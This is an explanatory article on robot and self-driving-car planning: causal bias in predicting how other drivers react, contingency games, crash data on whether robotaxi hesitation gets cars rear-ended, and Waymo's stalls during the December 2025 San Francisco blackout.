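A planner that can predict reactions may rely on reactions that people don't have. This is why Trautman and Krause rejected planners that treat the crowd as something the robot controls. They warned in 2010, in a passage that Trautman and Patel later reprinted, that the result would be an "obnoxious robot" and a potentially dangerous one. The model they had in mind, $p(f \mid z_{1:t}, f^{(R)})$, predicts the crowd's paths from the observations so far and the path the robot intends to take.

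Models of this kind still became common. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes their purpose as answering "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The planner in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts what another driver would do if the automated car weren't there, then assumes that any departure from this prediction is a response to the car. Its designers acknowledge that a driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead, but consider the assumption a useful approximation.

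Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, showed that such predictions can be overconfident even if a model has learned its data perfectly. The fault lies in what recorded traffic can teach. Suppose someone has recorded 100 chances to merge. In 70 of them the driver behind was willing to leave room, and in 30 the driver wasn't. Human drivers can usually tell the difference, so they merged in 68 of the first group and only 2 of the second. Among the 70 recorded merges, the other driver yielded 68 times, or 97%. A model trained on these recordings will predict that if a car merges, the driver behind yields 97% of the time. But an automated car that merges without looking for signs of willingness will find it only 70% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.)

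The recordings show what usually accompanies a merge, but planning a merge requires predicting what it would cause. In the notation of causal inference, the model has learned $p(x_H \mid x_R)$, the distribution of the human's movements $x_H$ when the car is observed to make the movements $x_R$. The planner needs $p(x_H \mid \mathrm{do}(x_R))$, the distribution of $x_H$ if the car carries out $x_R$ regardless of what the human does.

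Tang and colleagues demonstrated the difference with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 metres per second. The robot car was travelling at 5, so it would normally have yielded, but it accelerated hard to 10. The researchers simulated this 10,000 times. The conditional model predicted that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the robot car carried out the plan, the human driver sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise began braking much later than predicted. The conditional model had in effect treated the human as knowing the robot's plan in advance, whereas real drivers can respond only to what they have seen so far.

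This suggests a test for any model of reactions. A prediction for the next two seconds shouldn't depend on what the robot plans to do after that. Tang and colleagues applied the test to Trajectron++, a widely used prediction model, on real driving data. They divided the robot's six-second path into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the predictions for the first two seconds. The second and third parts together accounted for almost two fifths of the reduction in average error, when they should have accounted for none.

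The team then blocked the connection in the network that passed on this information. The dependence disappeared, and the average error stayed the same. The repaired model scored worse on another standard measure, how much probability a model gave to what really happened. A benchmark based on that measure would therefore rank the flawed model higher. Tang and colleagues didn't test how much the flaw matters on the road, and they expect its effects to show only in the small share of traffic that is highly interactive.

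Current planners still condition their predictions on the car's own plan. The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) gives its prediction model the car's entire planned trajectory. This could cause the same bias if the model can use later parts of the plan to predict earlier reactions.

INTERACT avoids this fault. Its prediction model predicts everyone's movement half a second at a time, and each step depends only on earlier ones. After each step, the software replaces the car's predicted movement with the planned one. INTERACT does this for five rough plans, such as changing lane early or staying behind the car in front, and then adjusts each plan to make it smoother and faster. It doesn't recalculate other people's reactions during the adjustment, because they probably respond to the car's general intention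 and not to its exact execution.

That assumption holds only for small adjustments, so INTERACT penalises a plan for straying from its original version. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty, the car made more progress, but its score out of 100 for keeping enough time before a possible collision fell by 6.3 points in a set of difficult scenarios and by 6.7 in a set of lane changes. The resulting plans, which they describe as "overconfident", still relied on the reactions predicted for the original plan.

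Another test measured how much predicting reactions helped by making INTERACT's forecasts independent of the car's plan. In the lane changes, this lowered its score by 4.4 points from 89.1, almost entirely because the car made less progress. In the other set, it made practically no difference. There were only 30 lane-change scenarios, so one failure could move a safety score by more than three points. The pattern is still plausible, because modelling reactions is useful where the car needs someone to make room, and elsewhere it adds another source of error.

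### Keeping a way back

A planner can use a prediction of how people will react without relying on it entirely. It can make a contingency plan, which has one shared first step and different continuations for different responses.

In the merge, suppose the driver yields with probability 0.7. Waiting costs 10 whatever the driver does. Committing to the merge costs 1 if the driver yields and 1,000 if not, which averages

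$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1000 = 300.7.$$

A planner restricted to these two options waits. Now add a third, in which the car edges towards the lane and watches. If the driver makes room, the car completes the merge at a total cost of 2, slightly more than committing at once. If the driver doesn't, the car pulls back and waits, at a total cost of 12. The average is

$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 12 = 5.0.$$

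Edging forward carries half the penalty of waiting, although the planner has no more information about the driver than before. The penalty is lower because the planner postpones its decision until the driver has responded.

| Chance that the driver yields | Wait | Commit | Edge forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 900.1 | 11.0 |
| 70% | 10 | 300.7 | 5.0 |
| 97% | 10 | 31.0 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

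Edging forward is the best option whenever the chance of yielding is between 20% and about 99.9%, so the planner doesn't need an accurate estimate. Even the inflated 97% from the recorded merges leads to the right choice. But a model that predicts yielding with certainty, as the conditional model did in Tang and colleagues' simulation, would lead the planner to commit. The planner would calculate an expected cost of 1, when the true expected cost is 300.7.

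The plan depends on the car being able to pull back. Suppose that when the driver doesn't yield, the car sometimes fails to pull back in time and incurs a penalty of 1,000 instead of 12. If this happens in more than about 1.7% of those cases, edging forward becomes worse than waiting. If the car edges out so far that another vehicle closes the space behind it, the car no longer has a contingency plan.

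In a contingency game, the planner also models the other agents as players. Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, write the robot's problem as

$$\min_{\tau_\theta}\; \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, J\big(\tau_\theta, \tau_\theta^{\text{others}}\big) \quad \text{with the same controls in every } \tau_\theta \text{ until time } t_b.$$

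Each scenario $\theta$ is one combination of intentions that the other agents might have, and $b(\theta)$ is its probability. The robot prepares a trajectory $\tau_\theta$ for every scenario. The trajectories are identical until the branching time $t_b$, because the robot can't act on information it doesn't have yet. After $t_b$ they may differ, since the others' behaviour should have revealed their intentions by then.

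*Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) describes a robot that needs to enter a room where another robot is working. If the other robot is already leaving, the first should head for the door and wait for it to come out. If the other robot is staying, the first should go where it can ask the other to leave. The planner estimates the probability of each case and blends the two routes accordingly.

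A contingency game plans only a few seconds ahead, so an agent that relies on it can keep avoiding collisions without making progress. Schweppe and Schmuck give the examples of a car that misses its motorway exit because it never merges into the right-hand lane, and warehouse robots that keep giving way to each other. They add a second planning layer that tracks long-term tasks and sets up a new contingency game whenever the situation changes. This adds liveness to the plan. They tested the method on real mobile robots, but they tested the driving version only in simulation.

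### Several people, several branching times

A robot often learns other agents' intentions at different times, but a plan with one branching time assumes that it will learn them all at the same moment. A robot crossing a path may see immediately whether the nearest pedestrian is stopping but need another two seconds to find out about the cyclist behind. If the plan branches early, the robot must commit before it knows what the cyclist will do, and if it branches late, the robot can't use what it has already learned about the pedestrian.

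Lechardoy and colleagues let the plan branch several times. After the first person's intention becomes clear, the robot drops the scenarios that no longer fit, and the remaining trajectories stay together until the next person's intention becomes clear. To set each branching time, the planner simulates what it would observe in each scenario, finds how long its uncertainty about that person would take to fall below a threshold, and uses the longest of these times.

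A September 2026 paper reported 100 pairs of simulated runs. In each run, a robot had to get past two people, the second of whom started moving late. Each person had two possible intentions. The robot succeeded if it passed both people in the time allowed without coming too close to either.

| | One branching time | Several branching times |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 66 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
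| Average time to calculate each step | 1.72 s | 0.46 s |

In the 62 runs where both plans succeeded, the multi-branch plan also had 15% lower costs and changed speed and direction less abruptly. The counts imply that only the multi-branch plan succeeded in 32 runs, only the single-branch plan succeeded in four, and both failed in two. Lechardoy and colleagues acknowledge that more branches aren't better in every interaction.

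The failures tended to occur when the two people were close together, the second was slow to start, and they had opposite intentions. More branches help little if the robot has no time to act between discovering one person's intention and discovering the other's. In some of these runs, the robot slowed down near the planner's safety limit and then froze, which can still happen with contingency planning, because its earlier movements had left it no acceptable way past the second person. In others, the solver ran out of iterations before it had reconciled the branches, and the robot came too close to someone.

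A larger demonstration put the robot car on a motorway behind slower traffic. Four other vehicles each had two possible intentions, giving 16 joint scenarios. Using the multi-branch plan, the car completed the overtaking manoeuvre safely in 58 steps, but using the single-branch plan, it did not finish before the simulation ended. Both plans had a limit of 25 solver iterations per step, so the single-branch plan might have done better with more computing time. The comparison also comes from a single trial of one manoeuvre.

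The planner took a median of 2.14 seconds to calculate each step. That is too slow for a motorway, where a car at 100 km/h covers 59 metres in that time. Even the 0.46 seconds in the smaller test is more than twice the 0.2 seconds each simulated step represents. The simulated traffic stood still while the planner worked. Each additional vehicle with two possible intentions doubles the number of scenarios, so six vehicles would produce 64. Lechardoy and colleagues solve the scenarios in parallel, which helps if there are enough processors.

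### People who don't follow the model

In these simulations, the other agents mostly behave as the planner's model predicts. In Lechardoy and colleagues' tests, each person or vehicle pursues one of the two intentions on the planner's list and solves the kind of optimisation problem the planner attributes to it, so the robot only has to find out which intention it has. A real pedestrian may have a third intention, or change their mind halfway across. He and colleagues simulate a driver who judges the automated car by the same leader-follower model that the planner uses, and they leave trials with human drivers to future work.

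Simulated drivers also start each run with no memory of the last one. Real drivers who have often seen automated cars edge forward and then pull back may learn to ignore them, just as pedestrians may learn to step out in front of a car that always stops. The 70% in the merge would then fall, and if it fell below 20%, the car would do better to wait. People who are busy with something else may not respond at all, as Stratton and colleagues found in Michigan.

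The merge example suggests that a road trial should first measure how often a real driver closes the gap behind a car that has begun to move out. If the car's retreat fails even one time in fifty, edging forward is worse than waiting, whereas an estimate of how often drivers yield can be wrong by a wide margin without changing the decision. None of these experiments measured how often real drivers close the gap.

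## Do hesitation and sudden stops cause crashes?

When the road ahead is clear or the light has turned green, most drivers expect the car in front to go. If a robotaxi brakes for no visible reason, or sets off and then stops again, the driver behind may run into it. On this hypothesis, needless caution causes crashes, even though the cautious car is the one hit.

### How a stop leads to a crash

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed $u$. The front car brakes at a rate $a_1$. The driver behind takes a time $t$ to react, then brakes at a rate $a_2$, no harder than the front car. To avoid a collision, the driver must have left a gap of at least

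$$ut + \frac{u^2}{2a_2} - \frac{u^2}{2a_1}.$$

If both drivers brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel. The driver behind is then safe only if the headway, the time gap between the two cars, is at least as long as the reaction time. The table shows the gaps needed at 50 km/h when the driver behind brakes at 6 m/s².

| Reaction time | Front car brakes at 6 m/s² | Front car brakes at 8 m/s² |
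|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | 17.9 m |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 24.9 m |
| 2.0 s | 27.8 m | 31.8 m |

At 50 km/h, a driver following 1.5 seconds behind another car has a gap of 20.8 metres. Suppose both cars brake at 6 m/s². If the following driver reacts within a second of the front car braking, both cars stop without touching. If the reaction takes two seconds, the driver hits the front car at about 33 km/h. Surprise can lengthen the reaction. A driver approaching a red light is ready for the car ahead to stop, while one who sees an empty road beyond that car may be checking a mirror.

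Speeds, headways, braking rates and reaction times predict crashes between human drivers. According to the University of Minnesota's *What's really behind rear-end highway crashes?*, a researcher named Chatterjee used them to correctly predict which slowdowns on a stretch of the I-94 motorway would end in rear-end crashes.

Other rear-end crashes happen at low speed. For example, two cars are waiting to turn right at a red light, which is generally legal in the United States once the way is clear. The front car moves off, and the driver behind follows while looking left for traffic. If the front car stops again two metres ahead, a driver accelerating at 1.5 m/s² hits it at 9 km/h, 1.6 seconds after setting off. The driver had plenty of room to brake but was no longer watching the car in front.

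The equation doesn't include the reason for braking. A car can be hit from behind whether it stops for a child or a plastic bag, but stopping for the child prevents a worse collision. Evidence that automated cars get hit while stopping is therefore not enough to support the hypothesis, which also requires that the stops were needless.

### Hesitation on video

In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied hesitation in 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos. They analysed sequences in depth instead of surveying them broadly (University of Copenhagen, 2023).

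Brown (2024) explains in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that drivers use movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. A car that stops at a junction may therefore seem to offer to let someone else go first, even if its software has only failed to find an acceptable path. If it then starts moving, it seems to withdraw the offer.

This explains how a halt could mislead the people nearby, but the footage can't show how often halts lead to crashes, because people choose which videos to post and a car that hesitates is more interesting to watch than one that drives normally.

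### What crash reports record

In *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* (2026), Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues looked for signs of surprise in crash records. The US Department of Transportation funded the work, which was done at the University of Wisconsin. They turned each crash into a sequence of events, such as "turns right, stops, gets hit", and used software to group crashes with similar sequences. They analyzed 555 crashes involving Cruise and Waymo cars and 39,270 involving human drivers in cities in the western United States. Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary and ended driverless operation in October 2023.

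Automated and human-driven cars differed most clearly in turns. Rear-end collisions made up 89% of automated cars' crashes in right turns and 83% in left turns. Human drivers who crashed while turning mostly collided at an angle with a vehicle coming from another direction (61% in right turns and 69% in left). Andriola and colleagues infer that automated cars hesitate more during turns, and that the drivers behind them don't expect this.

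The records do not fully support this inference. In one narrative Andriola and colleagues quote, a Waymo car set off at a green light, then stopped to yield to oncoming traffic, and a car behind bumped it at about 5 miles per hour. In another, a Waymo car was waiting to turn right on red while traffic crossed in front of it, and the car behind hit it at about 3 miles per hour. Both drivers evidently expected the Waymo to go, but both Waymos had stopped for real traffic. Andriola and colleagues also acknowledge that the narratives contain no information about the automated car's hesitation.

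The two sets of crashes were also reported differently, which makes rear-end collisions look more typical of automated cars. Companies had to report even slight contact, while the human crashes came from police reports. A bump at 3 miles per hour would appear in the companies' data but almost never in the police data.

A larger collection of reports has similar gaps. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information from 970 collision reports that companies filed in California between October 2014 and March 2026. In the largest category, with 266 reports (27%), a vehicle hit a stopped automated car from behind. Alam and colleagues suggest that drivers may not expect when or how much an automated car ahead will brake, even when the braking is legal.

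The reports don't contain enough data to test this suggestion. The other vehicle's speed was missing from 88% of them and the automated car's speed from 76%, so nobody can calculate headway or reaction time. The software put only 23 crashes in a category for stops caused by an obstruction or uncertainty, but each crash had only one category, and a needless stop that ended in a hit from behind would probably have gone under "rear end".

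The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 446 rear-end crashes in these reports between July 2021 and June 2025. The automated vehicle was the one hit in 97% of them. Of the driverless cars that were hit, 78% had already stopped at the moment of impact, 13% were moving at a steady lower speed and only 9% were slowing down.

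A car that brakes abruptly has often stopped by the time the next one reaches it, so the 9% may understate how often sudden braking is to blame. In the 33 km/h collision described earlier, the front car has been stationary for half a second when it is hit. "Stopped" can therefore describe a car that has just braked for no reason as well as one that has waited a minute at a red light.

### How many stops were needless?

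Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser at NHTSA, blames many of these crashes on phantom braking, which means braking hard for something that isn't there. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) describes her study of more than 200 crashes over about two years involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In nearly half of them, someone hit the automated car from behind, about twice the share among human drivers' crashes. In about half of the crashes, the car detected objects that didn't exist, while in 10% it missed a real one.

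Cummings advises drivers not to follow self-driving cars. She also says companies are too quick to blame "inattentive following" by the driver behind. Her objection has some force, because the companies write the crash reports and have an interest in how the crashes are described. But those reports are also weak evidence for diagnosing phantom braking, because they rarely record what the software detected.

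A later reading of Waymo's reports found much less of it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind:

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
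| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Only a couple of cases looked like possible phantom braking. In one, Waymo wrote that its car had stopped after detecting a potential emergency vehicle nearby, which may not have existed. In the other, the car started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason. A third car braked, perhaps suddenly, and changed lanes because of a real hazard, a dog that had run into the road, and the vehicle behind hit the car.

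The two counts cover different years and companies, and the second includes only the more serious crashes, so Waymo's software may have improved or phantom braking may mostly cause minor bumps. The counts also depend on how a reader classifies reports that give no reason for a stop. Half of the 48 crashes happened at stop signs and traffic lights, where a human driver would usually have stopped too.

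### Hard braking at Cruise and Zoox

NHTSA can demand data that companies don't publish. In its investigation of Cruise, summarised in *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), the agency counted 7,632 occasions on which the software braked hard. It found that Cruise's vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes involving hard braking. Four of these injured someone and involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

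That is about one crash for every 760 hard stops, but the ratio is of little use for judging needless braking. NHTSA identified the events by measures such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so the 7,632 may include stops that saved a life as well as stops that were unnecessary.

In the recall that followed, Cruise stated that its cars might brake unexpectedly if the software mispredicted the path of someone close behind, or wrongly responded to a perceived risk ahead. In the first case, the car could brake because of the road user most likely to hit it. Cruise updated the software and showed NHTSA data in which hard braking had become less frequent. The agency also reviewed incidents in which Cruise vehicles had become stuck in the road, and found no crashes or injuries among them.

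The evidence is clearer for Zoox. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to hard braking. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused an injury. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles and said it "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard".

Zoox's recall papers (2025) describe two of the crashes, which happened four days apart in April 2024. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated behind a Zoox test car, apparently to overtake it, just as the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test car and crossed from one side of the car's lane to the other. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the car.

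Both riders had left themselves little room, but the needless braking also contributed to the collisions, which probably wouldn't have happened without it. Zoox argued that such situations were too rare and the harm too minor for either problem to count as a defect, but it didn't dispute that the braking was unnecessary. It reported no further cases after April 2024.

Even frequent needless braking doesn't always lead to a crash. In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into phantom braking in about 695,000 Teslas, which have a human driver at the wheel. The agency's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 25,900 incidents and no collisions. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds on a fast road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

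Following distance helps explain this. If a car loses 20 mph (32 km/h) steadily over three seconds, a driver behind who doesn't react gets about 13 metres closer. At 110 km/h, a driver following 1.5 seconds behind has a gap of 46 metres. A driverless car that brakes to a standstill uses up far more of that gap, and has nobody on board to press the accelerator.

### Share and rate

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

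They started with companies' reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and incidents involving cars under manual control, they had 736 crashes. To make these comparable with police data, they read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They kept 159 crashes, including the doubtful ones, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars.

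The researchers compared Waymo's driverless cars, which had driven 50 million miles, with human drivers, who had about 900,000 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet operate.

| | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 900,509 | |
| Hit from behind in a two-vehicle crash | 13 | 96,452 | |
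| Hits from behind as a share of all crashes | 20% | 11% | 1.9 |
| All crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 |
| Hits from behind per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Hits from behind made up almost twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes, yet they happened 40% less often per mile. Both are true because

$$\text{rate of hits from behind} = \text{share of crashes} \times \text{rate of all crashes}.$$

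Hits from behind made up 1.9 times as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes, but Waymo's overall crash rate was only 0.32 times the human rate. Its cars were therefore hit from behind about 0.6 times as often as human drivers (1.9 × 0.32). The share was higher mainly because other kinds of crash were much rarer. For example, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. If a car never made a mistake, other people would cause all its crashes, and hits from behind could be most of them even if they hardly ever happened.

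Cummings's finding that the share was about twice the human one is therefore compatible with a lower rate, as are the 27% in Alam and colleagues' collection and the predominance of rear-end collisions in turns. A share reflects the mix of crashes that remain, so it can't show that stopping made any type of crash more frequent. Espeland (2026) presents the federal data in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* with the warning that "no safety claims are being made".

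The 40% figure is uncertain because it is based on 13 crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Teoh and colleagues therefore haven't shown that people hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than human drivers' cars. But the upper end of the interval is only 3% above the human rate, so a much higher rate is unlikely.

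The comparison also doesn't match road types well. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. On slow roads, a rear-end crash is less likely to be serious enough for a police report. The researchers couldn't correct for this because they had no mileage data by speed limit. Deciding what a reasonable person would report also takes judgement. Their data end in 2024, before Waymo's cars began driving more assertively and carrying passengers on freeways.

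The favourable figures apply only to Waymo, because other companies don't publish enough mileage to calculate a rate. Cruise and Zoox, whose braking led to recalls, are therefore missing from the comparison.

Even a rate well below the human one wouldn't show that Waymo's caution is harmless. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A less conservative policy might crash even less often than Waymo's current one. If four of the 13 crashes followed needless stops, better software might have lowered the rate from 0.26 to 0.18 per million miles.

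Caution may also replace severe crashes with milder ones. A car that stops halfway through its turn for oncoming traffic risks a bump from behind instead of a collision from the side. Among the 736 crashes, Teoh and colleagues judged that 72% of the side-on collisions might merit a police report, compared with 20% of the front-to-rear ones. Waymo's rate of side-on and angled collisions was 61% below that of human drivers, a reduction that could justify more bumps from behind.

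### The earlier test cars

An older comparison of crash rates supports the hypothesis. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) found that other vehicles hit automated test cars in California from behind 17.2 times per million miles between 2014 and early 2020, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers. The human rate came from recording equipment in more than 3,500 volunteers' cars, so it included minor bumps that were never reported to the police.

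Much of the gap came from where the cars drove. In business and industrial districts, the human rate was 7.6. Waymo's rate, mostly on commercial streets in Mountain View, was 10.4, which isn't significantly different. Cruise's rate was 43.6, but its cars drove in the dense traffic of central San Francisco, for which Goodall had no good human baseline.

The difference that remained was in cars standing still:

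| Hits from behind per million miles | Automated test cars | Human drivers in business districts |
|---|---|---|
| While moving | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| While stopped | 8.9 | 1.8 |

Goodall concluded that if the cars' behaviour was contributing to the crashes, the reason was more likely where and when they stopped than how sharply they braked. This fits cases where a car sets off, stops again and is bumped by a driver looking the other way. The finding is the best statistical evidence that hesitation gets cars hit, although most of these crashes happened at low speed and did little damage.

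Waymo's high rate of being hit from behind doesn't seem to have lasted. The 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied include 372, of any severity, involving Waymo's driverless cars. Even if all 372 had been hits from behind, the rate would be 7.4 per million miles, below the 10.4 that Goodall found for Waymo and about equal to the human rate in business districts. Only about a third of the 736 were front-to-rear crashes, so the true rate is probably nearer 3. Waymo's cars may now stop more predictably, but they were also driving in different places, with more than half of the later miles in and around Phoenix.

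### Telling a needless stop from a justified one

Needless braking has caused some crashes, as the Zoox cases show, and hesitation probably caused the early test cars to be hit more often at low speed. The evidence doesn't show that Waymo's cars are now rear-ended more often than human-driven cars, or that they are usually rear-ended after needless stops.

Counting hits on the automated car also misses some of the harm. In October 2025, a Waymo car took a wrong turn onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, because it wasn't equipped to continue. Understanding AI reports that four vehicles got around it safely. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell over 15 feet onto the road below. No vehicle hit the Waymo, so the crash wouldn't count as a hit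 from behind. The count would also miss crashes between other vehicles that result when many automated cars stop at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout.

A stop is needless if the car, given the information it had, could have kept going at no greater risk to anyone. To judge this, investigators would need a record of what the software detected and video to show whether it was there. They could then replay the scene in simulation without the braking. They would also need the speed and distance of the vehicle behind, since a stop that is harmless on an empty road may be dangerous with a motorcycle five metres behind.

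The improvements researchers have proposed would supply only part of the data needed. Teoh and colleagues want standard codes for damage, an end to fully redacted narratives, and compulsory mileage figures by month and place. These changes would make crash rates much quicker to calculate but wouldn't reveal why a car braked. Alam and colleagues want reports to describe lane positions and relative movement, which would help reconstruct the moments before impact. Neither proposal covers needless stops that end without a crash, and without data on those stops, nobody can work out how dangerous a needless stop is.

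Andriola and colleagues recommend simulator experiments in which people drive among automated cars. An experimenter could have the car ahead stop with or without a visible reason and measure how long drivers take to react. This would test the mechanism directly, though people in a simulator know they can't get hurt.

A company could also compare two versions of its braking software on the same streets, but serious crashes are so rare that this would be slow. At 0.26 hits per million miles, each version would have to cover about 190 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting that one had halved the rate. Waymo's whole fleet was driving almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025, so the trial would have taken about two years at that pace. If only a few percent of hits follow needless stops, eliminating those stops couldn't come close to halving the rate.

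Counting near misses would answer this question sooner than counting crashes. Robotaxis can track the vehicles behind them, so a company could record how often the driver behind has to brake hard after each kind of stop.

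## One cautious rule across a whole fleet: the San Francisco blackout

All the cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so a rule that makes one car hesitate can make hundreds hesitate at once. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at a PG&E substation contributed to a blackout across nearly a third of the city, and Waymo's cars began to stall at junctions where the traffic lights had failed.

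### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns in order of arrival. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote assistance that it may go, and waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo published a few days after the blackout, says the company set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment.

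Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

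*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move the car so that more units could get in. This was more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't have caused every obstruction.

An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. SFMTA doesn't say whether the delay harmed anyone.

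At 5:32 p.m. the city sent firefighters to another fire and told robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of the area. A Waymo car blocking Grant Avenue nearby delayed one of the units. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One person spent 53 minutes on the line. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo directly.

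Reports of stopped cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A manager told a city hearing that the company had let riders finish their trips, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Cars returning to a depot also had to cross intersections where the traffic lights were out, so they presumably kept sending requests for help.

### What the figures count

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves about 64, which is consistent with what Waymo told KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), that its own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two.

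The 829 cars had over 1,500 stoppages in total, an average of nearly two each. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, refers on its website to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but that figure is the number of stoppages.

The total is also a rough measure in other ways. Waymo points out that some stops were unrelated to dark signals, because a car stuck in heavy traffic or behind another stationary vehicle could also qualify. But a car that blocked a junction for 50 minutes counts the same as one that waited for two minutes. The city couldn't check the lengths or locations of the stops, because Waymo didn't publish them and claims confidentiality for the detailed reports it files with the CPUC.

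Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 stoppages happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings involved no stop that long. The rule therefore worked most of the time, though the figure doesn't show how long the cars waited before crossing.

The city's figures show how much busier its emergency services were than usual:

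| | Usual level | 20 December |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to 911 | 2,785 | 3,978 |
| Calls to the fire department (24 hours from 8 a.m.) | 507 | 801 |
| Reported incidents involving driverless cars | 6 (previous Saturday) | 42 |

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself, which left many signals dark. This is plausible, since human drivers also had to get through those junctions, and most of the extra 911 calls didn't concern driverless cars. SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the outage are hard to separate from those of the stranded cars.

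SFMTA also thinks 42 incidents is an undercount, because staff were too busy to write reports. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. First responders recorded moving stalled cars in at least four incidents, twice as many as Waymo knew of. Whatever caused the wider gridlock, the city's records link the ambulance's delay to one stopped car.

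### How a small increase in requests creates a long queue

An example with invented numbers shows how the backlog could form. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each moving car meets a dark signal every five minutes, and staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars ask for confirmation at 10% of the signals, staff receive

$$\frac{800}{5}\times 0.10 = 16$$

requests a minute and keep up. If the cars ask at 15% of the signals, staff receive 24 a minute, and a queue forms.

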